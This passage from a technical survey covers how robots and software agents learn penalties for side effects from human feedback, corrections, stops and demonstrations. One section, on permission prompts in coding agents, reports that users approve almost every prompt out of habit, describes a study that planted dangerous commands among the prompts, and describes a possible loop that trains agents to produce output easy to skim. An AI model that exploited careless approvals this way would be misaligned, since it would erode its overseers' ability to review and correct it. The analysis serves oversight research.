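Mapping a yes to 0 and a no to k assumes that an answer depends only on the state and the action. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone developed in 2008 and 2009 for training an agent entirely through human feedback, makes the same assumption. It treats each piece of feedback as an example of a fixed function of state and action, fits a model to the examples, and always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't plan ahead, because it assumes that the person has already considered the action's future effects. In the implementation in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), the model doesn't change when the person gives no feedback.

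MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback is fixed in this way. They asked crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without walking through green ones. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

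Each dog was scripted to behave badly, alright or well for the first two rounds, according to its description, and to take the alright route in the third. Everyone therefore saw the same first step in the third round, but its average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved alright and −10.8 if it had behaved well. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups.

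To explain this, the researchers propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage function:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the agent's usual policy π, and V^π(s) is the value of following π from state s onward. The difference is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does.

In the room with the doormat and the rug, suppose the robot can cross one cell of rug (value −10), cross one cell of doormat (−5) or go around both (0). If the robot usually crosses the rug, crossing the doormat has an advantage of −5 − (−10) = 5, and the owner approves. Once the robot has learned to go around, crossing the doormat has an advantage of −5 − 0 = −5, and the owner disapproves. A penalty learner would record 0 for the first answer and 10 for the second, although the harm to the doormat was the same both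 times. The average penalty it learns would depend on how long the robot kept crossing the rug.

The experiment is good evidence that judgements shift with past behaviour, but the ratings don't fit the advantage function exactly. An alright step by a dog that is usually alright has an advantage of about zero, yet its average rating was clearly negative, and no higher than the rating for an alright step after good behaviour. Participants were also rewarding and punishing a pupil, and nobody asked them whether a step had done any harm. A factual question about the rug might produce steadier answers.

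MacGlashan and colleagues based their learning method, COACH, on the advantage reading. Positive feedback makes the action just taken more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the feedback. They compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach TAMER to stay, then taught it to go forward. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The earlier rewards had set TAMER's estimate for staying high, and the single small reward lowered it. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. One of the researchers did the training, so the comparison shows how this failure can happen but gives little evidence of how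 often ordinary users would run into it.

However, COACH can't simply replace the yes-or-no mapping, because it changes the policy directly and produces no penalty function. The planner would have nothing to minimise within the slack. Advantages are also measured against a baseline that changes as the agent improves, so advantages from different weeks can't be added up along a route.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) consider three things a person might mean by feedback: the immediate reward for the action, whether the action matches the policy the person has in mind, or the action's advantage. They show that the original COACH can converge to a poor policy under the first two because it ignores the discount factor, and they prove that a modified version converges under all three. In their grid-world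 simulations, TAMER did well with feedback about the intended policy but poorly with immediate rewards.

For side effects, it matters which of these meanings the penalty method assumes. R_N scores immediate harm, but Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people don't typically give that kind of feedback. A person may say no to a harmless push across bare floor because the robot is heading for the rug. The robot would then penalise both the approach and the crossing, counting the same harm twice, and might avoid floor that it could safely cross to get elsewhere.

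*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) also reports evidence of shifting standards, from a larger group of 50 people who gave live ratings while watching agents learn three video games for 5 to 10 minutes each. Similar stretches of play received very different ratings, which the researchers attribute to rising expectations. However, they support this with plots of individual evaluators, which can't separate a drifting standard from plain inconsistency. Their remedy works in either case, because it compares ratings only within a window of ten (about five seconds) and treats differences below 5% of the scale as ties. A reward model trained on these comparisons did better than one trained on the raw ratings when the feedback was of good quality, and pooling the evaluators' models helped when it was not.

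Comparisons of this kind show which action is worse but not which actions are harmless. A side-effect penalty must be zero for harmless actions, because an error of one unit per step would make every long detour look harmful. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central insight of this research is that human feedback is not a reward in the usual sense. A designer who still wants a fixed penalty should probably ask about the effect ("Did this mark the rug?") instead of the robot's conduct ("Was that good?"), and repeat some early questions after the robot has improved. If the answers have changed, the designer needs to replace the early ones.

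### Permission prompts in software agents

Software agents now ask for approval on a much larger scale than household robots do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user answers yes or no to each proposed action, and these answers appear to be ready-made labels for which actions are safe.

Claude Code users almost always approve the actions they are asked about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands are probably routine, and a careful user would approve those too, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. A plan, unlike a single command, shows what the agent is trying to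 do, but it also gives people more to disagree with, so closer attention can't explain the whole gap.

A controlled study gives more direct evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its classifier. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers before their approval was useful evidence that an action was safe.

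These approvals provide little information. Suppose, for example, that 5 in every 100 proposed actions are harmful, and the user approves all 95 harmless ones.

| Harmful actions the user refuses | Chance of harm before the answer | Chance of harm after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 13.6% (average in the study) | 5% | 4.3% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 5% | 4.8% |

Approval given out of habit therefore can't be used to label an action as safe. Recording a penalty of zero for it would treat a 4.8% chance of harm as no chance at all. A refusal is more informative because the user had to break the habit to give it, but people also refuse commands just because they are unnecessary.

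Even users who read a permission prompt carefully may approve an action despite some side effects, because they are in a hurry to get the job done. Approval is therefore at best a lenient test of whether an action is harmless. It also doesn't necessarily extend to similar actions. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but had misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. One cause was that the user had approved something similar before. A random forest trained on approvals would make the same mistake if its features didn't distinguish between, for example, deleting a local copy of some code and deleting the shared copy.

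Many actions are logged as approved even though nobody looked at them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About 43% have standing rules that allow any script in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that training agents on such approvals could create a feedback loop. Tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and training then favours agents whose output is easy to skim, which makes careful review even harder. Mitchell et al. argue that this could happen but do not measure it. A learned penalty would be open to a similar loop, since each careless approval lowers the penalty for an action, the planner then chooses that action more often, and the user has more chances to approve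 it carelessly.

### Separating examined answers from habitual ones

The most direct remedy is to treat an unexamined approval as missing data, as TAMER treats silence. The system then stays as uncertain about that action's penalty as it was before the prompt. Approvals from a standing rule are easy to identify and exclude. For the rest, the system needs signs that the user was paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time rises with the action's complexity, whether refusals become rarer over a session, and whether the user asks for more information when the stakes are high. They acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever it measures.

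Discarding approvals also introduces a bias. Suppose a user gives 97 approvals and 3 refusals, and only 10 of the approvals show signs of attention. Keeping only those 10 raises the share of refusals in the data from 3% to 23%. The forest will then predict too high a penalty where similar actions have received both answers, though this does no harm if the features separate good actions from bad ones perfectly. Giving the examined approvals extra weight, so that each also represents discarded ones like it, would correct the bias if the examined cases are typical.

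Planting known errors is a more objective check. The operator occasionally inserts an action that is certainly harmful, records whether the user refuses it, and never lets it run. Mitchell and colleagues propose that missed errors trigger a break or a change of reviewer. The results would also show how much weight to give that user's approvals, which is information a noise model for human answers needs.

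A small set of reliable answers can help to clean up a large unreliable one. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) describes a method that learned successfully with up to 40% of the feedback wrong, given a small set of correct feedback to start from. This result may not apply to the average tester in the calculation above. Only about 4% of that tester's answers would be wrong, but every error would be a harmful action marked as safe, and the errors would cover 86% of all the harmful actions. *CANDERE-COACH* leaves such one-sided errors, and tests on people, to future work.

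Asking less often may improve the labels more than any later correction. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving prompts for actions that need human judgement and grouping related actions so a person can review them together. Grouping makes it harder to learn a penalty, because rejecting a batch of twelve actions doesn't identify the harmful one. The reviewer would have to point to it, which takes more effort than clicking a button but yields a label for a single action. A second person could also re-examine a random sample of past approvals when rested. That sample would supply the small reliable set and include actions that the first person had approved without reading.

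## Learning from corrections and stops

A person who watches a robot work responds only to what it does, whereas most questions a robot asks about randomly chosen actions concern places where nothing can go wrong. In the procedure of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the robot follows its primary policy while a person monitors it. If the person sees an unacceptable action, they interrupt and name an acceptable one for that state, or the least harmful one if every available action would do harm. The robot then continues until it reaches the goal or the person interrupts again.

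The robot turns each trip into labels as follows:

- Where the person interrupted, the correction gets a penalty of 0 and every other action in that state gets the fixed penalty k.
- Where the person stayed silent, the action the robot took gets a penalty of 0.

This procedure separates side effects from poor task performance because the robot already knows the task reward and starts with the best policy for it. No correction can improve the task score, so the person must be objecting to something the task model leaves out. This inference fails if the task model is wrong, if the person doesn't realise that the robot's route is the fastest, or if the robot is still learning its task, as in much of the recent work on corrections.

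### How one correction condemns a safe action

Suppose a robot starts with a box in a cell that has a one-cell-wide strip of wool rug to the east, a doormat to the west, and bare floor to the north and south. The robot is about to push the box east when the person interrupts and tells it to go north. The table shows the labels from the correction rule, with k = 10, alongside what the robot would learn by comparing only the correction and the rejected action.

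| Push | Surface | True penalty | Correction rule | Comparison only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | bare floor | 0 | 0 | lower than east |
| South | bare floor | 0 | 10 | unknown |
| East | rug | 10 | 10 | higher than north |
| West | doormat | 5 | 10 | unknown |

The person never objected to going south. They may have said "north" only because it came to mind first, but the rule gives south the same penalty as the rug.

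This can send the robot back over the rug. Suppose the northern route around the rug adds four moves, the southern route adds two, and the slack is three. The northern route is too long, and the southern route now has a learned penalty of 10, the same as crossing the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues' planner breaks ties in favour of the task, so the robot pushes the box east across the rug. With the correct label for south, it would have gone south and avoided the rug.

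The person's silence can't show that the southern route is harmless either, because the primary policy never goes that way. If the person says "south" on a later trip, the random forest will average the two answers and predict a penalty of about 5 for both north and south. Either route then looks better than the rug, but bare floor looks as bad as the doormat.

The bias grows with the number of actions. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) simulated a small racing car that drove through houses and chose at each step from 64 metre-long paths. In one version, the teacher's path had a cost of 0 and the other 63 each had a cost of 100, presumably including some almost identical to the teacher's.

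Comparing only the correction with the rejected action avoids this. The robot can fit its penalty function by minimising

−log σ(R_N(s, rejected) − R_N(s, correction)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The loss is small when the rejected action has a much higher penalty than the correction. South doesn't appear in the formula, so this correction gives it no penalty directly. The comparison is also more accurate when every action does some harm. If the person chooses the doormat over the rug, the correction rule records the doormat as harmless, whereas the comparison records only that it is less harmful than the rug.

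Comparisons still can't show which actions are harmless, so the robot also needs examples of actions that a person has labeled harmless. Apart from that, comparisons may be informative enough. Schmittle and colleagues also tested a version in which the teacher chose between the car's path and a random one. In the house where the teacher wanted the car to avoid doors, every form of feedback they tested, including these comparisons, brought the car's error close to zero within 5,000 steps. The teachers were programs, so the result doesn't show how well people's comparisons would work.

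### What a stop reveals

A correction shows that the person prefers a particular alternative to the robot's action. Someone who redirects the box north prefers that route to crossing the rug, but might have let the robot cross if there had been no way round. A stop shows that the person would rather the robot did nothing than continue. If stopping means that the box doesn't arrive, they would rather lose the delivery than let the robot carry on. Unlike a correction, this is evidence of how severe they consider the side effect. It is weaker evidence in a simulation, where the person loses nothing by stopping the robot.

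A stop labels one action as unacceptable and gives no information about the alternatives. If a person stops a robot as it moves east onto a rug, the robot still has no feedback about going north, south or west. A planner that treats unlabelled actions as harmless may then send it over the doormat. A correction, however, identifies at least one action the person would accept.

The replacement action can also help explain why the person objected. If the person sends the robot on a longer route, they probably care about something other than speed. A stop doesn't show whether the person was protecting the rug or thought the robot was going the wrong way. However, almost anyone can press a stop button, while giving a correction requires knowing a better action and being able to communicate it.

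### When silence means approval

Schmittle and colleagues treat silence more cautiously than the correction rule does. They apply no loss to an action the teacher doesn't correct, since silence may mean only that the action was good enough. Their programmed teachers intervened when an action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. In two of the three houses, the car stopped improving while it still made sizeable errors, which the researchers attribute to setting this threshold too high. Similarly, a robot will not learn to avoid small stains from the corrections of a person who tolerates them.

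People also miss things they wouldn't tolerate. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that tried to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half.

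Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and so miss more of its mistakes. Instead, people missed 2.8% of the competent robot's failures and 11.3% of the poor robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the attempts where the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the poor robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

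These rates can be used to estimate how often a robot was failing when people stayed silent. Without intervention, the poor robot would have failed 48 of its 64 attempts. People let about 5 of those failures pass, along with nearly all of the 16 successes, so roughly a quarter of the attempts they let pass were failures. The same calculation for the competent robot gives about 1%. Wang and colleagues report 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and advise designers to rely less on silence when a robot is competent. But those percentages don't match their own miss rates and numbers of attempts, which support relying on silence more when a robot is competent.

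The participants knew exactly what a mistake looked like and believed that successful attempts would earn them more money. Someone watching for side effects that nobody has listed will probably miss more than they did, even though a robot that causes side effects is usually good at its task.

Repeated silence is stronger evidence of acceptance only if the person's lapses are independent. At a miss rate of 11.3%, the chance of missing three rug crossings in a row is about 1 in 700. But if the person can't see the dirt from where they are sitting, they will miss every crossing, and each trip will add another false approval. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that constant oversight may be infeasible in many settings. A system therefore needs evidence that the person was watching and could see the effect before it records silence as acceptance.

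### Late reactions

If the person reacts late, the penalty can fall on the bare floor beyond the rug, and the correction rule then also treats the rug as harmless. If the person interrupts only after the box has crossed three cells of rug, all three get a penalty of 0 because the person didn't interrupt while the box was on them.

Such delays can be much longer than a reaction time. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that people supervising a simulated car sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. In Wang and colleagues' study, people let the poor robot go further before correcting it. When the arm moved in its ordinary, efficient way, people corrected the competent robot with about 14% of its path remaining, and the poor one with less than 5% remaining.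 *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also reports that the decision to intervene depends on the robot's past behavior as well as its current state, and that late corrections are less informative.

The simplest remedy is to treat every step in a fixed period before the interruption as bad. Zhu and colleagues tried this with an earlier method, expert intervention learning. It performed poorly when they marked all of the preceding 30 steps as bad, some of which were harmless. Treating the steps outside that period as good didn't fix the problem. On a simulated highway, the car drove faster than almost all the others but crashed or left the road on every run. The researchers attribute this to the assumption that a lack of intervention means approval, which made the learned costs too optimistic.

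Their own method asks the person how late each intervention was, on a scale of four:

1. The car has made a minor mistake.
2. It has made a significant mistake, such as one that will cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It will crash or leave the road unless someone acts immediately.
4. It has already crashed, or the person can't prevent it.

The method assumes that a person intervenes when the total penalty for recent actions exceeds their current tolerance, which this scale measures. If someone intervened when their tolerance was 3, the preceding sequence of actions had a total penalty above 3. If they did not intervene during another sequence when their tolerance was 2, its penalty was at most 2, so the first sequence was worse. An intervention at level 1 can't be ranked against no intervention at level 3, because the sequence without an intervention might have the higher penalty. By comparing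 many sequences, the method learns a penalty for each action without penalizing every action that came before an intervention.

On the highway, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for a method that only copied the corrections. When the researchers replaced people's answers about delay with a rougher guess, the 34% rose to 58%. The improvement over copying was smaller at a simulated intersection where other cars often blocked the road, from 45% to 40%.

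The method would need two changes before it could learn a side-effect penalty. First, people would have to say whether they were rating harm or poor driving, because the scale mixes the two. Level 1 includes a slight slowdown, and level 2 includes missing a clear opportunity to finish the task. Second, the method would need a different way to use the person's own actions. It currently adds random changes to them and trains the cost function to treat the size of each change as its cost. A safe action therefore gets a higher cost the more it differs from the person's, which is a graded version of the correction rule's bias. However, without this step, the car crashed or left the road in 99% of runs.

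When a person intervenes late, labels based on how the trip ends can also be wrong. If the person steers the box off the rug and it then arrives safely, labeling the whole trip a success also rewards the push that put it on the rug. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) therefore applies the outcome label only to the robot's actions after the person hands back control. This avoids crediting the push, but a trip can still be labeled a success when the rug is dirty.

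### Learning from the moments around a correction

One correction can also provide information about states where nobody intervened. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show a human supervisor a forecast of where a simulated car will be over the next ten steps, or one second. If the forecast shows a crash, the supervisor takes over. The method records the supervisor's action as better than the car's and assumes it would also be better in the next few predicted states.

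In the rug example, suppose the robot is two cells short of the rug and the person turns it north. The method also records "north is better than east" for the next cell, which is correct. If the method extends the comparison to a state where the box is on the rug, the label may be wrong, because pushing north may drag the box over just as much wool as pushing east. A longer horizon covers more of the states the robot is likely to reach, but makes the labels less accurate. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on performance that reflects this trade-off, and in their driving tests the best horizon was four steps.

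With a human supervisor, the car reached its destination in 76% of test runs after 10,000 training steps, of which the person controlled 2,900. The next-best method reached 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. In a test with a simulated supervisor, removing the comparisons and only copying the supervisor's actions cut the success rate from 81% to 42%.

These results concern learning to drive, and the method doesn't separate side effects from poor task performance. The car had no access to the task reward, and the simulated supervisor took over if the car was about to crash or was driving too slowly. In two robot-arm tasks, it took over whenever the predicted task reward was too low. The method also produces a policy rather than a penalty that a planner could weigh against the task. One could fit a penalty to its comparisons only if people intervened solely because of side effects.

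Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, look back as well as forward. Using 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm, they fit a function that scores how good the arm's behaviour seems to a person. One set of comparisons assumes that each point on the corrected path is better than the matching point on the path the robot had planned. The other assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse before the person intervened:

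V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) for every moment t before the intervention,

where x_t describes the robot's behaviour at time t.

The comparisons from after the intervention were better for working out which goal the person had in mind, while those from before it were better for predicting when the person would intervene. During model selection, the average error in predicting that time was 0.94 seconds with the earlier comparisons and 1.18 with the later ones. Combining the two sets worked well for both purposes, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot.

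The assumption of steady decline doesn't suit a side-effect penalty. As the robot approaches the rug, its prospects get worse, but each push across bare floor is still harmless, so a penalty based on V would count the same harm twice. The scores also can't separate harm from task failure, because people were correcting an arm that put shapes in the wrong place. Only the comparisons between the corrected and planned paths are easy to apply to side effects, and only if the person was objecting to harm.

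### A statistical guarantee from a few stops

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses stops to build an alarm for a quadcopter. A person watches simulated flights and stops each one when it first seems unsafe. The method saves the state at each stop and sounds the alarm whenever a later flight comes close enough to one of these states.

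Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that determines how close is close enough. Suppose the person has stopped 25 flights, and the user will accept a miss rate ε of 20%. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each of the 25 saved states, measure the distance to its nearest neighbour among the other 24.
2. Sort these distances and take number ⌈(25 + 1) × (1 − 0.2)⌉ = 21, counting from the smallest. Call it r.
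3. Sound the alarm in any state within r of a saved state.

The basic idea is that if the next unsafe state comes from the same source as the first 25, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 26, so it has a 21/26 chance, or about 81%, of being among the 21 smallest. Feldman and colleagues prove that the alarm catches at least 80% of unsafe states on average, even though the same 25 states both define the region and set its size. With 25 stops, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%.

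The guarantee applies to whole flights. If a flight reaches a state where the person would have stopped it, the chance that no alarm sounds is at most ε. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so an alarm that sounded constantly would satisfy it. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also considering how close the drone is to states from safe flights. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of training flights, so with an unlucky set of 25 stops, the chance of a missed alarm could exceed ε.

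The guarantee assumes that new flights resemble the labelled ones. The drone must use the same policy, start under similar conditions and face the same hazards, and the person must keep the same standard. In one simulation with a target miss rate of 5%, all the labelled flights began on one side of a room, and the miss rate rose sharply as more of the later flights began on the other side. When a quarter of the labelled flights began on that other side instead, the miss rate stayed near 5%.

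The guarantee also depends on the person's judgement. If they always stop the drone two seconds late, the alarm can sound two seconds late and still meet the guarantee. If they never notice a type of damage, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The most serious limitation for learning a side-effect penalty is that replanning changes the policy. Feldman and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that hit obstacles in 52% of flights. When they made its planner avoid the alarm region, it still crashed in 32% of flights, and most of the new collisions were at the corners of obstacles, outside the region. Penalising entry instead of forbidding it gave a crash rate of 30%. The best approach kept the original policy until its planned path entered the region, then steered towards a previously recorded safe flight, which cut the rate to 14%. A household robot that replans around a learned penalty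 would therefore need new stop data from the routes it now takes before anyone could claim the same guarantee.

Whether the method separates side effects from task failure depends on why people stop the robot. In one experiment, a researcher stopped 45 of 200 simulated flights because the drone seemed unlikely to complete its task of flying through a gate. In another, a researcher stopped 52 of 100 flights for reasons such as passing too close to a table or flying through a ladder. That drone already had a planner for reaching its goal, so these stops were much closer to feedback about side effects. The drone then made 30 real flights with the modified policy and generally stayed outside the alarm region, but occasionally entered it.

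Even stops of this kind show only whether a state is inside or outside the region, so they can't show that a broken lamp is worse than a scuffed table. Asking the person for a reason and a severity label after each stop would supply both missing pieces of information, and the questions could wait until the robot was standing still.

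## Learning from demonstrations

A robot that already knows its task needs to work out why a person demonstrating it left the route that the robot's primary policy would have taken, rather than copy them. One method, demo-action mismatch, compares the person's actions with the robot's own in each state and penalises the robot's action wherever they differ. Another, constraint inference, uses whole routes to infer what the person gave up task reward to avoid.

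### Comparing actions state by state

For demo-action mismatch, Saisubramanian and colleagues collect a limited number of demonstrations, each running from start to goal. In every state along a demonstration, the robot compares the action its primary policy would take with the one the person took. The policy's action gets a penalty of 0 if the two match and the fixed penalty k if they differ.

Suppose the floor is bare everywhere and the robot has to push a box two cells east and two cells north. The primary policy goes east first, while the person goes north first, which takes the same four moves and is equally free of side effects. The table shows the labels for k = 10.

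| Cell (east, north) | Person pushes | Primary policy pushes | Penalty for the policy's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | north | east | 10 |
| (0, 1) | north | east | 10 |
| (0, 2) | east | east | 0 |
| (1, 2) | east | east | 0 |

Two harmless pushes now have the penalty for severe damage. Because the random forest doesn't receive the box's coordinates, it averages the four labels and predicts a penalty of about 5 for every push over bare floor.

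That error can send the robot back over a rug. Suppose it has learned from other feedback that each rug cell has a penalty of 10, and its slack allows a 13-move detour. The 10-move direct route crosses seven bare cells and three rug cells, for a learned penalty of 7 × 5 + 3 × 10 = 65. The detour crosses 13 bare cells, for a penalty of 13 × 5 = 65. The planner breaks ties in favour of the task, so the robot crosses the rug.

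A designer could avoid this by counting any action that is equally good for the task as agreement. North was as good as east, so the robot would no longer infer a penalty from the person's choice. But if the person chose north to avoid a rug to the east, the robot would not learn that either. Several demonstrations can help distinguish the two cases. According to *Shades of Success* (2026), demonstrations of one task rarely follow the same path but consistently preserve what matters. If ten people take five different routes and none crosses the rug, deliberate avoidance is a better explanation than chance.

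Mismatch also gives no information about places the person never goes. If the rug is in the lounge and every demonstration runs from the hall to the kitchen, the robot gets no labels for rugs, even if the person repeats the delivery many times.

Demonstrating in the lounge may not help either. A careful person steers around the rug, so the box is never on it. The robot's policy differs from theirs at the last bare cell before the rug, and the push from that cell gets the penalty. But the label is attached to the surface under the box, so the forest learns to associate the penalty with bare floor. It could associate the penalty with the rug only if the state included the surface ahead. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations leave a gap in unvisited states, and in their experiments more demonstrations did not always reduce side effects.

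### Inferring what the demonstrator avoided

A person who takes 13 moves when 10 would do probably has a reason for the extra three. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses this reasoning to recover constraints shared by several tasks with known costs. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) ranks possible constraints by how likely each would make the demonstrations.

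They assume that people choose a route ξ with task reward R(ξ) with probability

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ breaks no constraint in the set C, and 0 otherwise.

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably people pick the better route, and people choose at random when it is zero. Dividing by Z(C), the sum of exp(βR) over all routes that C allows, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding a cell removes routes from this sum, which makes every remaining route more likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing a route that somebody took.

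In a three-by-three grid with a rug in the centre, the box starts in the middle of the west side and the goal is in the middle of the east side. Each move has a reward of −1, and β is 1. The robot may not enter a cell twice or use more than four moves, which leaves seven routes. The shortcut over the rug takes two moves, and the other six routes take four. Of those six, one follows the north edge, one follows the south edge, and four pass through one corner cell and the centre. Under the model, the shortcut has a probability of 55% and each of the other routes about 7.5%.

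Four people demonstrate the task, and all of them go along the north edge. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It rules out constraints on the cells they used, which include the start, the goal and the whole north edge.
2. It scores the other cells by the share of expected routes that pass through them. The centre scores 85%, the middle of the south edge 22%, and each southern corner 15%.
3. It forbids the centre. Only the two edge routes remain, so the probability of each demonstration rises from 7.5% to 50%.
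4. It checks how much the fit improved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the predicted and demonstrated routes. The gap has fallen from 2.59 to 0.69, so the algorithm keeps the constraint and looks for another. It stops when the next one would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold.

Forbidding a cell on the south edge would close the remaining gap of 0.69. That gap is above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their examples, so their algorithm would forbid clean floor as well as the rug. If just one of the four people had gone south, the group would have used every cell except the centre, and the algorithm would have stopped with the right answer.

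Adding constraints one at a time avoids searching through every combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that the constraints chosen this way remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

They tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would make that move even without the ban. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method located the obstacle but wrongly marked three other cells as forbidden. An obstacle is an easier case than a side effect such as dirtying a rug, because everyone has an obvious reason to walk around an obstacle, but some people don't mind a dirty rug.

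The method can also forbid a feature, such as the box being on any rug, and this constraint would carry over to other rooms. But it records only what is forbidden, not how bad each violation is, so a planner would have to penalize putting the box on a doormat and on a wool rug equally. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain results and also estimates how much risk the demonstrator tolerates.

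### Why several constraint sets fit the same data

The four demonstrations along the north edge are consistent with a ban on the centre, a ban on the centre and one southern corner, or a ban on every cell that nobody entered. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the algorithm may choose any combination of bans, the most likely answer is always to ban everything unseen in the demonstrations. Their threshold favours shorter lists of bans, but that preference comes from the designer rather than the demonstrators.

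The ambiguity would be worse if the robot also had to learn its task reward instead of knowing it from the start. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraints can produce the same trajectories.

Demonstrations of different tasks narrow the possibilities further, because a cell that one delivery has no reason to enter may lie on the best route for another. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty for doing so. From demonstrations of one task, the method learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. From demonstrations of all ten tasks together, it recovered approximately the whole maze. Learning from each task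 separately and then averaging the results did not work.

Identifying a constraint exactly can take far more data. Kim and colleagues give a condition that requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. A 15-by-15 box problem with 450 states and four moves would need 1,800 policies. Each expert must also be able to earn more task reward by breaking the constraint. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) similarly warns that inference can be inaccurate if the demonstrations never interact with the constraints.

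Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unnecessary. They prove that an agent that learns from enough tasks will, on average, be about as safe as the experts in new tasks from the same distribution. This result is useful for a robot that makes the same kinds of deliveries every week, but it doesn't cover the first delivery to a newly furnished room.

Some ambiguity remains even with perfect demonstrators. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that a learner can't use safe demonstrations to distinguish states where the harm has happened from states where it has become inevitable. A driver who never splashes pedestrians also never approaches a puddle too fast to brake in time. The learned constraint therefore rules out such approaches as well as the splash itself, and which approaches it rules out depends on the demonstrator's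 brakes. A car that followed this constraint would slow down earlier than it needed to if its brakes were better than the demonstrator's, and might slow down too late if they were worse. This matters less for objects that don't keep moving, such as a box that stops after every push.

*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that explores after a demonstration to find out which of several constraints applies, partly because practised demonstrators may leave out informative contact with objects. The drawback for side effects is that the robot would dirty the rug in the course of learning about it.

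### SafeQIL and the cost of caution

A robot that forbids everything unseen may be unable to do its job, while one that trusts high task rewards in unfamiliar places may cause harm. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, try to balance these risks without inferring an explicit list of constraints. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate φ(s), the probability that state s belongs to the demonstrations. It uses this estimate in two ways:

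- In familiar states, the agent learns mainly from the task reward. In unfamiliar ones, it learns mainly from a safety reward of log φ(s), which is about −0.7 when φ is 0.5 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01.
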